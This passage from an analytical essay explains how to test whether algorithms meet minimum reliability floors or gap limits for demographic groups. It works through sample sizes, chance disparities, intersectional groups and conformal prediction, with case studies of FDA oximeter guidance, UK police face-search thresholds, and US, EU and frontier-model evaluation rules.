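cases without a failure. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, that is 299. The test is cheap but harsh. A system that is right 99.5% of the time, comfortably above the floor, gets through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Allowing one error makes the test more forgiving but raises the number of cases to 473.

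In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages, where a failure means mistaking a minor for an adult. They set the software's cut-off just above the highest age it gave to any minor in the test, and acknowledge that choosing the cut-off after the test can make the result look better than it should. In a simulation with 600 minors, the cut-off was 26.9 years, and the software wrongly flagged 29% of adults. A minimum standard for one kind of error can be easy to meet if the other kind is allowed to increase.

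Dividing the test cases between groups weakens the evidence for each group. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if a model produces no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%. If those prompts were divided equally among ten languages, the upper bound for each language would be 5.6%.

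Measuring the gap between two groups takes more data than checking each group against a minimum, because the gap combines the uncertainty in both groups' estimates. If a system is about 95% reliable for each group, a tester needs about 1,825 cases to estimate one group's rate to within one percentage point either way. Estimating the gap with the same precision takes about 3,650 cases from each group.

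For example, suppose a tester checks Model 2, which is right 93% of the time for X and 87% for Y, against a floor of 85% and a gap limit of eight points. Y's rate is two points above the floor, and the true gap of six points is two below the limit. The tester wants the model to have a 90% chance of passing each test.

| Test | Cases from X | Cases from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 85% | 130 | 2,600 |
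| Gap limit of 8 points | 3,800 | 3,800 |

Testing the floor takes few cases from X because X is far above it. This advantage over the gap test is smaller than it looks if X is a large group whose cases cost almost nothing to collect. With unlimited data on X, the gap test needs only about 2,400 cases from Y.

All these figures assume that test cases are independent. If a tester collects 100 recordings from each of 30 speakers, and a tenth of the variation in errors comes from differences between speakers, the 3,000 recordings measure the error rate only about as precisely as 275 independent ones would.

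### Twenty groups

With 20 groups, a tester has 20 results to check against a minimum standard, but 190 pairwise gaps to check for equal reliability. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) needed 28 equivalence tests to compare just eight models. Comparing every group with one reference group would reduce the 190 tests to 19, but two groups could each be within five points of the reference and still be ten points apart.

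Running more tests usually creates more chances to succeed by luck. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, shows this for a drug that does nothing. The chance of wrongly finding a benefit rises from 2.5% with one measure to about 22% if success on any one of ten independent measures is enough, so the developer has to use a stricter test for each.

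Floors don't need that correction, because the system must pass the test for every group. A system below the floor for group Y can be approved only if it passes Y's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other 19 tests can't make that more likely. The same reasoning applies to a gap limit that every pair of groups must meet.

A system that meets the standard for every group can still fail, because it must pass a separate test for each one. If there are 20 groups and each test has a 90% chance of passing such a system, its chance of passing all 20 independent tests is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. To raise that to 90%, each test needs a 99.5% chance of passing the system, which takes roughly twice as many cases per group. A regulator could instead let a system fail one test in 20, which raises the chance of approval from 12% to 39%, but the failed group may be the one the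 minimum is meant to protect.

The protection against false approval also holds only for a single attempt. If a system sits exactly on the floor for one group and the developer may retest it with fresh cases each time, it has a 40% chance of passing that group's test at least once in ten tries. Huang and Hooker recommend that auditors set the measure, the tolerance and the sample before they look at any data.

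### Gaps that come from chance

Suppose a system is right exactly 95% of the time for every group. The groups' measured scores will still differ a little, and the gap between the highest and lowest grows with the number of groups. The table gives the average size of this gap in percentage points.

| Groups | 400 cases per group | 8,000 cases shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
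| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

If a regulator tested this system on 20 groups and compared the raw gap with a limit of three points, the regulator would usually reject it, even though its true gap is zero. Raw scores are also misleading when the standard is a minimum, because the lowest of the 20 scores would average about 93%, two points below the true score.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six of the summary measures they examined overstate disparities in this way. The usual method of attaching a margin of error, which resamples the test data many times, made things worse. In simulations with 100 equally served groups, the resulting 95% intervals never once contained the true disparity of zero. Their remedy starts from the variance of the groups' scores and subtracts the part that chance would produce,

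$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\hat\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score. A second correction allows for the noise that resampling adds, and with it the intervals contained the truth over 99% of the time.

On the Adult income data, the uncorrected method indicated clear differences in recall by race and by age. After correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out equal recall. Some of those groups were tiny, so this isn't evidence that recall was equal. The correction applies to the variance, so a tester can't use it directly under a standard that limits the largest gap.

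### Which groups to test

Testing separately by race and by sex can miss a failure that affects only people of a particular race and sex. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly by race and sex, and a program that gives a positive result only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each sex get a positive result, but no Black woman does. Testing against a minimum can miss the same kind of failure. In that population, a program that is right 98% of the time for Black men and white women and 76% of the time for everybody else is right 87% of the time for each race and each sex, so it passes a minimum of 85%.

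Testers could check combinations of attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes already define 1,024 groups. A standard also cannot protect every conceivable group, because the people a program gets wrong are themselves a group, and its reliability for them is zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that fairly simple rules can define using characteristics such as race, sex and age.

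Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group for which a model violates the standard can be computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice, an auditor can use ordinary machine learning to train a second model that identifies the people for whom the first performs worst. The researchers did this with 18 protected attributes in data on US communities. Searching so many groups will also turn up some that did badly in the sample only by chance, so the auditor should test any findings on new data.

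One measure multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues object in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) that this can leave small groups unprotected. A 40-point disparity for 1% of people counts the same as a 0.8-point disparity for half of them.

Multicalibration extends the search to risk scores. It requires calibration in every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection, including overlapping ones. A developer can approach it by repeatedly finding a group and a range of scores where the predictions are off, and shifting those predictions towards the observed rate. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and showed that the resulting model need not be much more complicated than the descriptions of the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that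 industry made little use of multicalibration at first, partly because developers struggled to list the groups. The method in *MCGrad* doesn't need a list, and Meta runs it in hundreds of models.

Multicalibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't ensure that the scores separate the sick from the healthy, so a regulator would still need to set a minimum for recall.

### Small groups and missing records

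A sample large enough for building a model can still include very few people from a small group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes hospital data on acute kidney injury in which 8% of patients are Black and 2% are Asian. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum that one standard calculation recommends for building the model, contains about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. Even if a model were right about all 13, a tester could conclude only that its reliability for Asian patients is above 79%, so this sample could not show that the model meets an 85% floor for them.

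A significance test that presumes equality can't show that a very small group is at a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a program turns down 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them turned down, before anyone can show a disadvantage. If the test instead presumes failure, a developer can't prove compliance for a very small group, so somebody has to decide which presumption applies.

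*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating these groups as unresolved. The tester can collect more data, pool similar groups, or examine other evidence, such as which inputs the program uses and how people apply its results. More data is clearly the best option where it exists. The full kidney dataset, for example, has 508 Asian patients.

Pooling estimates a group's reliability partly from other groups' results. Suppose a model is right for 10 of 13 patients in a group, or 77%, and the average across similar groups is 90%. If the tester gives that average the weight of 50 patients, the pooled estimate is 55 out of 63, or 87%. This may well be a better guess than 77%, but it meets an 85% minimum mainly because of other groups' results. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to collect more data, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe for a small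 group.

Testers often don't know which group each person belongs to and have to guess from names or addresses. The audit of the Illinois insurers used the make-up of each zip code. Huang and Hooker warn that such guesses bias the measured gap. Suppose 90% of the people labelled X are from X, and 70% of those labelled Y are from Y. Model 1, which scores 96% for X and 84% for Y, would appear to score 94.8% and 87.6%. The measured gap would shrink from 12 points to 7.2, and the model would appear to meet an 85% floor that it actually fails for Y.

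A tester who knows how often the labels are right can recover the true gap of 12 points by dividing 7.2 by $0.9 + 0.7 - 1$. But this works only if the model does as well for people with wrong labels as for the rest of their group. Members of Y who live in mostly X neighbourhoods may differ from other members of Y in ways that affect the model's performance.

### When the groups' cases differ

Testers commonly measure a model separately for each group and treat a gap as a sign of unfairness, which can mislead even when the measurements are exact. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that, as with Hedden's coins, even the best possible model will generally have gaps when the groups' circumstances differ.

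Suppose a program reads clear scans correctly 98% of the time and hard ones 70% of the time, whoever the patient is. If 80% of group X's scans are clear but only half of group Y's are, the program is right 92.4% of the time for X and 84% for Y, entirely because the two groups have different mixes of scans.

To detect this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the test cases so that the comparison population has the same mix as the group being assessed. With Y's mix, the program would be right 84% of the time for X too, so the gap disappears. The factor to hold constant depends on why the groups differ. If they differ only in how common a disease is, and the model doesn't use group membership, recall and the false positive rate will already be equal. If the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups, matching the groups on symptoms won't explain the gap.

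The researchers found examples of both patterns in US census data. When they predicted people's incomes, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted who had public health insurance, differences in the inputs generally didn't explain the variation, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

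A gap that disappears after reweighting may still reflect a fault in the program. Hard scans may be hard only because the developer trained the program on few of them, and Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a badly fitted model from an unavoidable difference. The method also can't correct a biased sample without assumptions about the bias. If doctors order scans for Y's patients only when disease is advanced, the program will seem to find Y's tumours more reliably than it would in proper screening.

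Reweighting is useful under a gap limit because the developer needs to know what to fix. For a floor, the right figure is the unadjusted one from a representative sample, because Y's patients get 84% whatever the reason.

### Guaranteeing a minimum by giving wider answers

A developer can also build a minimum into the system's output. Conformal prediction does this by replacing a single answer with a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at least, say, 90% of the time. For software that estimates ages, it works as follows:

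1. Run the software on people whose ages are known and who played no part in training.
2. List the sizes of its errors in order.
3. Find the error that about 90% of the list does not exceed. With 99 people, this is the 90th smallest.
4. Give every new person a range that extends that far on either side of the estimate.

The method needs no assumptions about how the software works, only that new people resemble those in the list. But the 90% is an average over everyone, and as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the ranges may contain the truth too rarely for one group and more often than necessary for another. The solution is to keep a separate list for each group, so that

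$$\Pr(\text{range contains the truth} \mid \text{group } g) \ge 90\% \text{ for every } g$$

Suppose X is 80% of shoppers and Y is 20%, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years for X and four for Y.

| Method | Range for X | Range for Y | Contains true age, X | Contains true age, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list for everybody | ±4.0 years | ±4.0 years | 95% | 68% |
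| One list per group | ±3.3 years | ±6.6 years | 90% | 90% |

The second method meets the floor for Y and makes X's ranges narrower, but its answers are less useful for Y. If a shop asks for identification unless the whole range is above 18, people in X need an estimated age of 21.3 to avoid the request, and people in Y need 24.6. The two groups now have equal coverage, so the system would also pass an equality standard on that measure, even though Y's ranges are wider than X's. Widening X's ranges to match would remove that difference without helping anyone in Y.

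Small groups are a problem here as well. With 13 people in Y's list, the largest error sets the range for the whole group, so one unusual face could make it very wide. With fewer than nine people, no finite range can guarantee 90% coverage. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles overlaps by giving people who belong to several groups the widest of their groups' ranges. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups and to people whose membership is known only as a probability, which would help where demographic records are missing. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that no method can promise useful ranges with 90% coverage for each individual without further assumptions.

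A developer could also meet the guarantee with a useless product, such as one that answers "between 0 and 120" nine times out of ten and gives an empty range the tenth time. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) rules this out by requiring 90% coverage at each width of range as well as in each group. Software that always answered "between 0 and 120" would still pass, so a regulator who accepts ranges as proof that a minimum has been met must also limit their width for each group.

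## What do existing standards for deployment require?

Most regulators have avoided setting numerical requirements that a tester could check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed some for pulse oximeters, finger clips that use light to estimate a patient's blood oxygen level. Oximeters use an algorithm, though usually not AI, to turn the sensor signal into an estimate, which can be less accurate for patients with dark skin. British police had no comparable rule when they chose the settings for their facial recognition searches.

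### Testing oximeters on different skin

Some oximeters read too high on dark skin, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends a laboratory study to catch this. Researchers lower the oxygen levels of at least 150 healthy adults, to as little as 70%, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood measurements. They group the volunteers by forehead skin tone on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale into light (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and dark (8 to 10). Each group supplies at least 25% of the volunteers and at least 30% of the pairs.

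The oximeter should then pass three tests:

- **Overall error:** the error across all volunteers is below 3%.
- **Skin-tone gap:** the largest difference in bias between any two skin-tone groups is below 3.5 points when the true oxygen level is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
- **Measured-color gap:** the same limits apply to the change in bias across a 100-point range of skin color, which an instrument measures where the sensor touches the skin.

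Bias is the average error, so a device that reads two points too high as often as two points too low has none. The overall error, called $A_{\text{rms}}$, also counts scatter. If $b$ is the bias and $s$ is the spread of the errors around it, then

$$A_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{b^2 + s^2}$$

The manufacturer has to show with 95% confidence that the device meets each limit, so a small study makes it harder to pass, as in an equivalence test.

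The FDA has therefore set a minimum for everyone taken together and a limit on the gaps between groups, but not a minimum for each group. To see why this matters, suppose half the pairs come from each oxygen range and 30% come from the dark group. Devices P and Q are right on average for the other two groups, while device R reads 1.5 points too high for all three. The spread of their errors is 2.1 points for P, 1.5 for Q and 2.2 for R. Assume the study is large enough to establish these figures, and that the test of measured color agrees with the comparison of skin tones.

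| Device | Bias gap, low oxygen | Bias gap, high oxygen | Error, everyone | Error, dark group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.42% | 3.04% | Passes |
| Q | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.80% | 2.35% | Fails |
| R | 0 | 0 | 2.66% | 2.66% | Passes |

Device P passes even though its error for the dark group is above 3%, because better readings for the other groups lower the pooled figure. Device Q is the only one that fails, although it is the most accurate of the three for every group. A rule that required only an error below 3% in each group would reject P and accept Q and R.

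Both gap limits also measure only average error, not scatter. If a device is right on average for every group, but its errors have a spread of 4 points for patients with dark skin and 2 points for other patients, the bias gap is zero and the pooled error is 2.8%. The device passes even though its error for patients with dark skin is 4%.

There is still a reasonable argument for limiting differences in bias. A hospital that learns its oximeters read 1.5 points too high for everybody can start treatment at a slightly higher reading. It can't easily do that if the bias depends on skin tone, and repeating a reading usually won't remove the bias. But a cap on each group's bias would address this more directly, and would also penalize R for its uniform overestimate. In 2022, an FDA advisory panel suggested lowering the limit on pooled error instead, to make oximeters more accurate overall.

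### Objections to the oximeter study

In *JAMA*, Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues called the draft a significant improvement. Their objections, which appear in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, mostly concern the study rather than the choice between a gap limit and a floor.

The biggest concern is cost. Lipnick and colleagues expect that only one or two manufacturers could run studies of 150 people soon, since few laboratories can do them. Prices could rise, and some clinics could end up with fewer oximeters. The expense of proving compliance, rather than the minimum standard itself, would then block an improvement. A patient with dark skin may be better off with a less thoroughly tested oximeter than with none. Lipnick and colleagues would let manufacturers justify smaller studies, with the number of volunteers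 depending on how the device performs.

They also think the draft could accept a study with too few dark-skinned volunteers. Only half of the dark group has to meet the FDA's instrument-based definition of very dark skin, and the group can be a quarter of the study, so volunteers who meet that definition could make up as little as 12.5% of the study. Suppose that, at low oxygen, a device reads 4.5 points too high for that half and 1.5 points too high for the rest of the group. The group's average bias would be 3 points, within the limit of 3.5. The test based on measured color should catch some devices like this, which is a good reason to have it.

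The limits rest on preliminary data from one or two oximeters, according to Lipnick and colleagues. Passing would also be weaker evidence of performance in hospitals than it seems, because manufacturers can oversee their own studies and may warm volunteers' hands to improve the signal. Some data suggest that warming could even mask differences between skin colors. Even an accurate test result is easy to misread, because a device with no bias and an error of 2.3% is still off by more than 4.5 points in about one reading in twenty.

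None of this is in force yet. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalizing the oximeter guidance was a second-tier priority, to be published if resources permit. Until then, the FDA's 2013 guidance remains, which recommends testing on as few as ten healthy adults, two of them with dark skin. The final version will not bind manufacturers either, although they may face liability for devices that fall short of it.

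### What a stricter face search changes

The British face search gives each possible match among about 19 million custody images a similarity score and discards those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some true ones. The National Physical Laboratory measured both effects at five thresholds. The false match rates below are for searches where the person is not in the database.

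| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. The person harmed usually, but not always, belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests.

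| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, about 130 would return a false match. The top match would be a white man in about 38 of them, an Asian man in 35, a Black man in 21 and a Black woman in 12. At a threshold of 0.90, none would return a false match. White men therefore benefit most from a stricter threshold in absolute numbers, while Asian men and Black women benefit far more relative to how often the police arrest them.

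Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, so it is not leveling down. But it also reduces true matches unevenly, so closing the gap in false matches opens a gap in true matches. At 0.90, the software still finds 97.9% of Asian subjects who are in the database, but only 91.3% of white subjects, 86.9% of Black subjects and 83.0% of Black men. A missed match benefits a guilty person, but not the victim or the family of a missing person, since the police also use these searches to identify the missing and the dead.

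A threshold of 0.85 would satisfy a fairly demanding version of either standard. At that threshold, the system finds at least 95% of true matches for every group the laboratory reported and returns false ones in at most 1.5% of searches, with gaps between groups below five points on both measures. Strict equality in false matches requires a threshold of 0.90, at which the gap in true matches between Asian men and Black men is 16 points. These results come from fairly good photographs, though, and the same threshold may discard many more true matches with a blurred CCTV still.

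### How the police chose

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey revealed this from police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

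The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a rate of 25,000 searches a month, so that is 10,500 fewer searches a month with any result. But the percentages include searches that return only the wrong people, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost.

The laboratory's results allow a rough guess at the effect of the change. If the higher threshold behaved as 0.90 did in the test, all 14 results per 100 searches would be true matches. At that threshold the software finds 91.9% of the people who are in the database, so the database would have held the right person in about 15 searches. The old threshold would have found nearly all 15. On these assumptions, the police lost about one true match per 100 searches and avoided about 41 searches that returned only wrong people.

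The real loss was probably larger, because true matches score lower when the picture is poor. According to the police documents, forces complained that a tactic they had found effective now "returned results of limited benefit". An officer who gets no result can't tell whether the software missed the suspect or correctly found nobody, so some of the complaints may have been about losing false leads. The police could find out by checking a sample of old searches whose correct answers they now know.

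The news site DESIblitz quotes the officer responsible for the database defending the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm". Protecting the public is a real consideration, and trained staff review every match. But the police chiefs were trading off missed suspects against false suspicion, which falls most heavily on Asian people and Black women. No rule set how much of either was acceptable. British public bodies must give "due regard" to equality, but that duty covers how they make decisions, not the error rates that result.

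Outsiders had little chance to object. In the written answer *Police* (Jones, 2026), the minister dates the first draft findings to March 2024, and the Home Office published the report in December 2025. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that the ICO had not been told earlier. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that the police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

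The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use, but published figures give some clues. The Home Office reports that at the operational setting the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a face-search vendor, cites police inspectors' figures showing that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is even higher than the 56% before the threshold was raised.

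### The replacement, and the next rulebook

The police had alternatives to both versions of this trade-off. They were running version 5.5 of the Cognitec software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the vendor says its later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Idemia replacement is another option. If better software can find the same suspects with fewer false matches, regulators should assess the choice of software as well as the threshold.

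However, the evidence for the replacement is weaker than the Home Office's wording suggests. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same collection of faces, which includes only 60 Black women. The Home Office relies on the test finding no *significant* variation between groups, but a test that small can miss a gap that matters. Even if the software made no false match in the roughly 590 searches that used those women's photographs, their true rate of false matches could be as high as 0.5%, or higher if errors cluster in particular people. At 0.85, the old software also had no significant variation in false matches, although its measured rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women.

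A good setting can also be available without being compulsory. In its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (March 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police were still using the old algorithm outside a pilot, and whether the new one's unbiased settings would be compulsory. The Home Office had earlier described changes to the settings as a matter of operational policy for the police.

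The letter also raised allegations that facial recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities. Police documents from November 2025 had recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That is only mildly reassuring, since the record depends on forces noticing and reporting their mistakes.

Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the *Guardian*'s coverage, adds that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. Others uploaded blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The human check meant to make a loose threshold tolerable is therefore less dependable than the Home Office had suggested. The inspectors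 also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, so people who should not be in the database could be falsely matched.

A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had promised a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards, but it did not include any error rates. Whether that body protects anyone from false matches will depend on whether it sets limits for each group and applies them to the settings police actually use.

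### Other rules, by type

Elsewhere, rules about unequal performance rarely come with a number, and none of the following sets a numerical minimum for each group.

| Rule | Type | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths rule | Gap | A selection rate at least 80% of the highest group's |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Gap | None |
| EU AI Act, accuracy | Floor for the whole system | None |
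| EU AI Act, performance for groups | Disclosure | None |
| New York City law on hiring software | Disclosure | None |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Disclosure | None |
| EU AI Act, biased data | Process | None |
| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Process | None |

Of these standards, only the four-fifths rule sets a figure. Failing it counts as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice shuts out one group more than another, whatever the employer intended, but it does not automatically bar a hiring tool. Under US employment law, the employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would serve the employer with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. This last step is close to Lazar and Stone's predictive justice, because it depends on whether somebody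 could have done better.

The rule compares selection rates, not reliability, so software that picks applicants at random passes easily. If equal numbers of people from each group apply, the hiring screen that finds 90% of qualified applicants from X and 60% from Y fails, because Y's selection rate is 67% of X's. The employer could comply by raising recall for Y to 72% or by cutting recall for X to 75%.

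Since 1991, US law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Many of the methods that equalize error rates, and many that enforce a minimum, use different cut-offs for different groups.

### The federal retreat and the states

The US government has largely stopped enforcing rules of this kind. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, then moved to close those based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organizations it funds.

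Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But a rejected applicant sees only their own result, not each group's selection rate. Without an agency to demand those rates, even a clear numerical limit on the gap between them is hard to enforce.

Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for them. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to claims over automated hiring. This gives employers a reason to test, but the rules don't specify how large a gap is allowed. Texas's AI law, which also took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It prohibits AI systems built or used with the intent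 to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

Colorado's act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, legislators postponed its start. That December, another executive order criticized the act, saying it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on groups. Thomsen's cancer clinic example illustrates this worry, since perfectly accurate software there fails a test of equal diagnosis rates. This is a good objection to a rule that requires equal outputs, but a duty of reasonable care doesn't require them. A developer could meet that duty by collecting better data for the group the system serves worst.

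### Publishing results without a pass mark

New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the ratios between those rates. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure could help an applicant who sues.

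The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, from the same month as the oximeter draft, is similar. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant groups of patients, such as those defined by sex, age or race, and explain how well their data represents the people who will use the device. It doesn't set a general minimum for the worst-performing group or a maximum gap between groups. That is understandable, because the guidance covers software as different as scan readers and sepsis predictors, and the harm of an error varies widely between them. A reviewer can still object to a poor result for one group, but manufacturers can't know in advance what will count as poor. Taylor lists finalizing this guidance among the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

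Disclosure works best for a buyer who has alternatives. A hospital that learns that a model finds 87% of cancers in one group and 96% in another can look for a better model, or have doctors double-check scans from the group with the lower rate. A job applicant who reads the same kind of report usually has to accept whatever software the employer chose.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines several types of rule for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. These duties concern process, so a developer can fulfil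 them and still have a large gap in reliability between groups.

Article 13 requires the instructions for a system to state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The technical file that developers keep for regulators must also cover accuracy for those groups.

Article 15 comes closest to setting a minimum. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but it doesn't define the level or apply it to each group separately. A regulator could reasonably decide that a tumor detector with 95% recall overall and 60% for one group isn't appropriately accurate for that group. The developer could reply that the article concerns the system as a whole, and that the instructions disclosed the weakness. The developer might also use the instructions to exclude that group from the system's intended use. As with any restricted release, excluding those patients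 helps them only if the software is worse than their current care.

Technical standards could supply the missing numbers. Delays in writing them were one reason the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

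## What would each standard mean for frontier models?

Regulators wrote most of these rules for products that do one job. A hospital that buys a tumor detector knows what the software is for and usually records each patient's age and sex, so a tester can measure recall for each of those groups. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, might explain a blood test, draft a complaint to a landlord and debug a website. Its users differ in language, dialect, education, disability and political outlook, and the developer often knows none of this.

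Nobody could test every combination of task and group. Suppose a regulator wants 99% reliability, at 95% confidence, for every combination of 1,000 tasks and 42 languages. The smallest test, which allows no errors, needs 299 cases per combination, so somebody would have to grade about 12.6 million answers, even before dividing the speakers of any language by dialect or schooling. A standard for frontier models therefore has to start from the harms that matter most. A wrong answer mostly hurts the person who asked, while help with a weapon hurts somebody else, and political favoritism hurts whichever side gets less help.

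### What an average over languages can hide

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gives results on two multilingual tests. GMMLU consists of exam questions in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Fable 5.1 answered 94.0% correctly on average, up from 93.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. MILU tests knowledge of local culture in English and ten Indian languages, and Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on it.

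These scores are high, but they are averages over languages, so a regulator can't use them to check a gap limit or a floor. If Fable 5.1 scored 95% in 41 of the GMMLU languages, it could have scored 53% in the last one and still averaged 94%. The rise of 0.4 points since Fable 5 is also consistent with a gain of 0.75 points in 41 languages and a loss of 14 points in the other. Nothing suggests that either happened, though Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

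An average does sometimes put a bound on the worst case. If a test has the same number of questions in each of $K$ languages and the average error rate is $e$, then

$$\text{error rate in the worst language} \le K \times e$$

because the worst language can't have more errors than all the languages together. For GMMLU this gives 42 times 6%, or 252%, which rules out nothing. The bound is useful only when there are few languages and few errors.

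### A floor for factual and medical help

For factual questions, a floor would require a minimum share of correct answers in each language, as judged by fluent speakers. The minimum could be based on the harm an error would cause or on the help people would otherwise get. Because frontier models can translate, it could also be based on how accurately they answer through translation, an option that doesn't exist for a tumor detector.

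Suppose a model answers 96% of medical questions correctly in English but only 84% in Yoruba. If its translations preserve the meaning of both the question and the answer 95% of the time, then translating the question into English, answering it in English and translating the answer back would get at least 91% right. The developer could therefore remove more than half of the gap without teaching the model any more medicine. This is good evidence that much of the gap is avoidable, which is otherwise hard to establish. The method works less well for questions about local law, food or customs, where the English answer may be wrong for Yoruba speakers.

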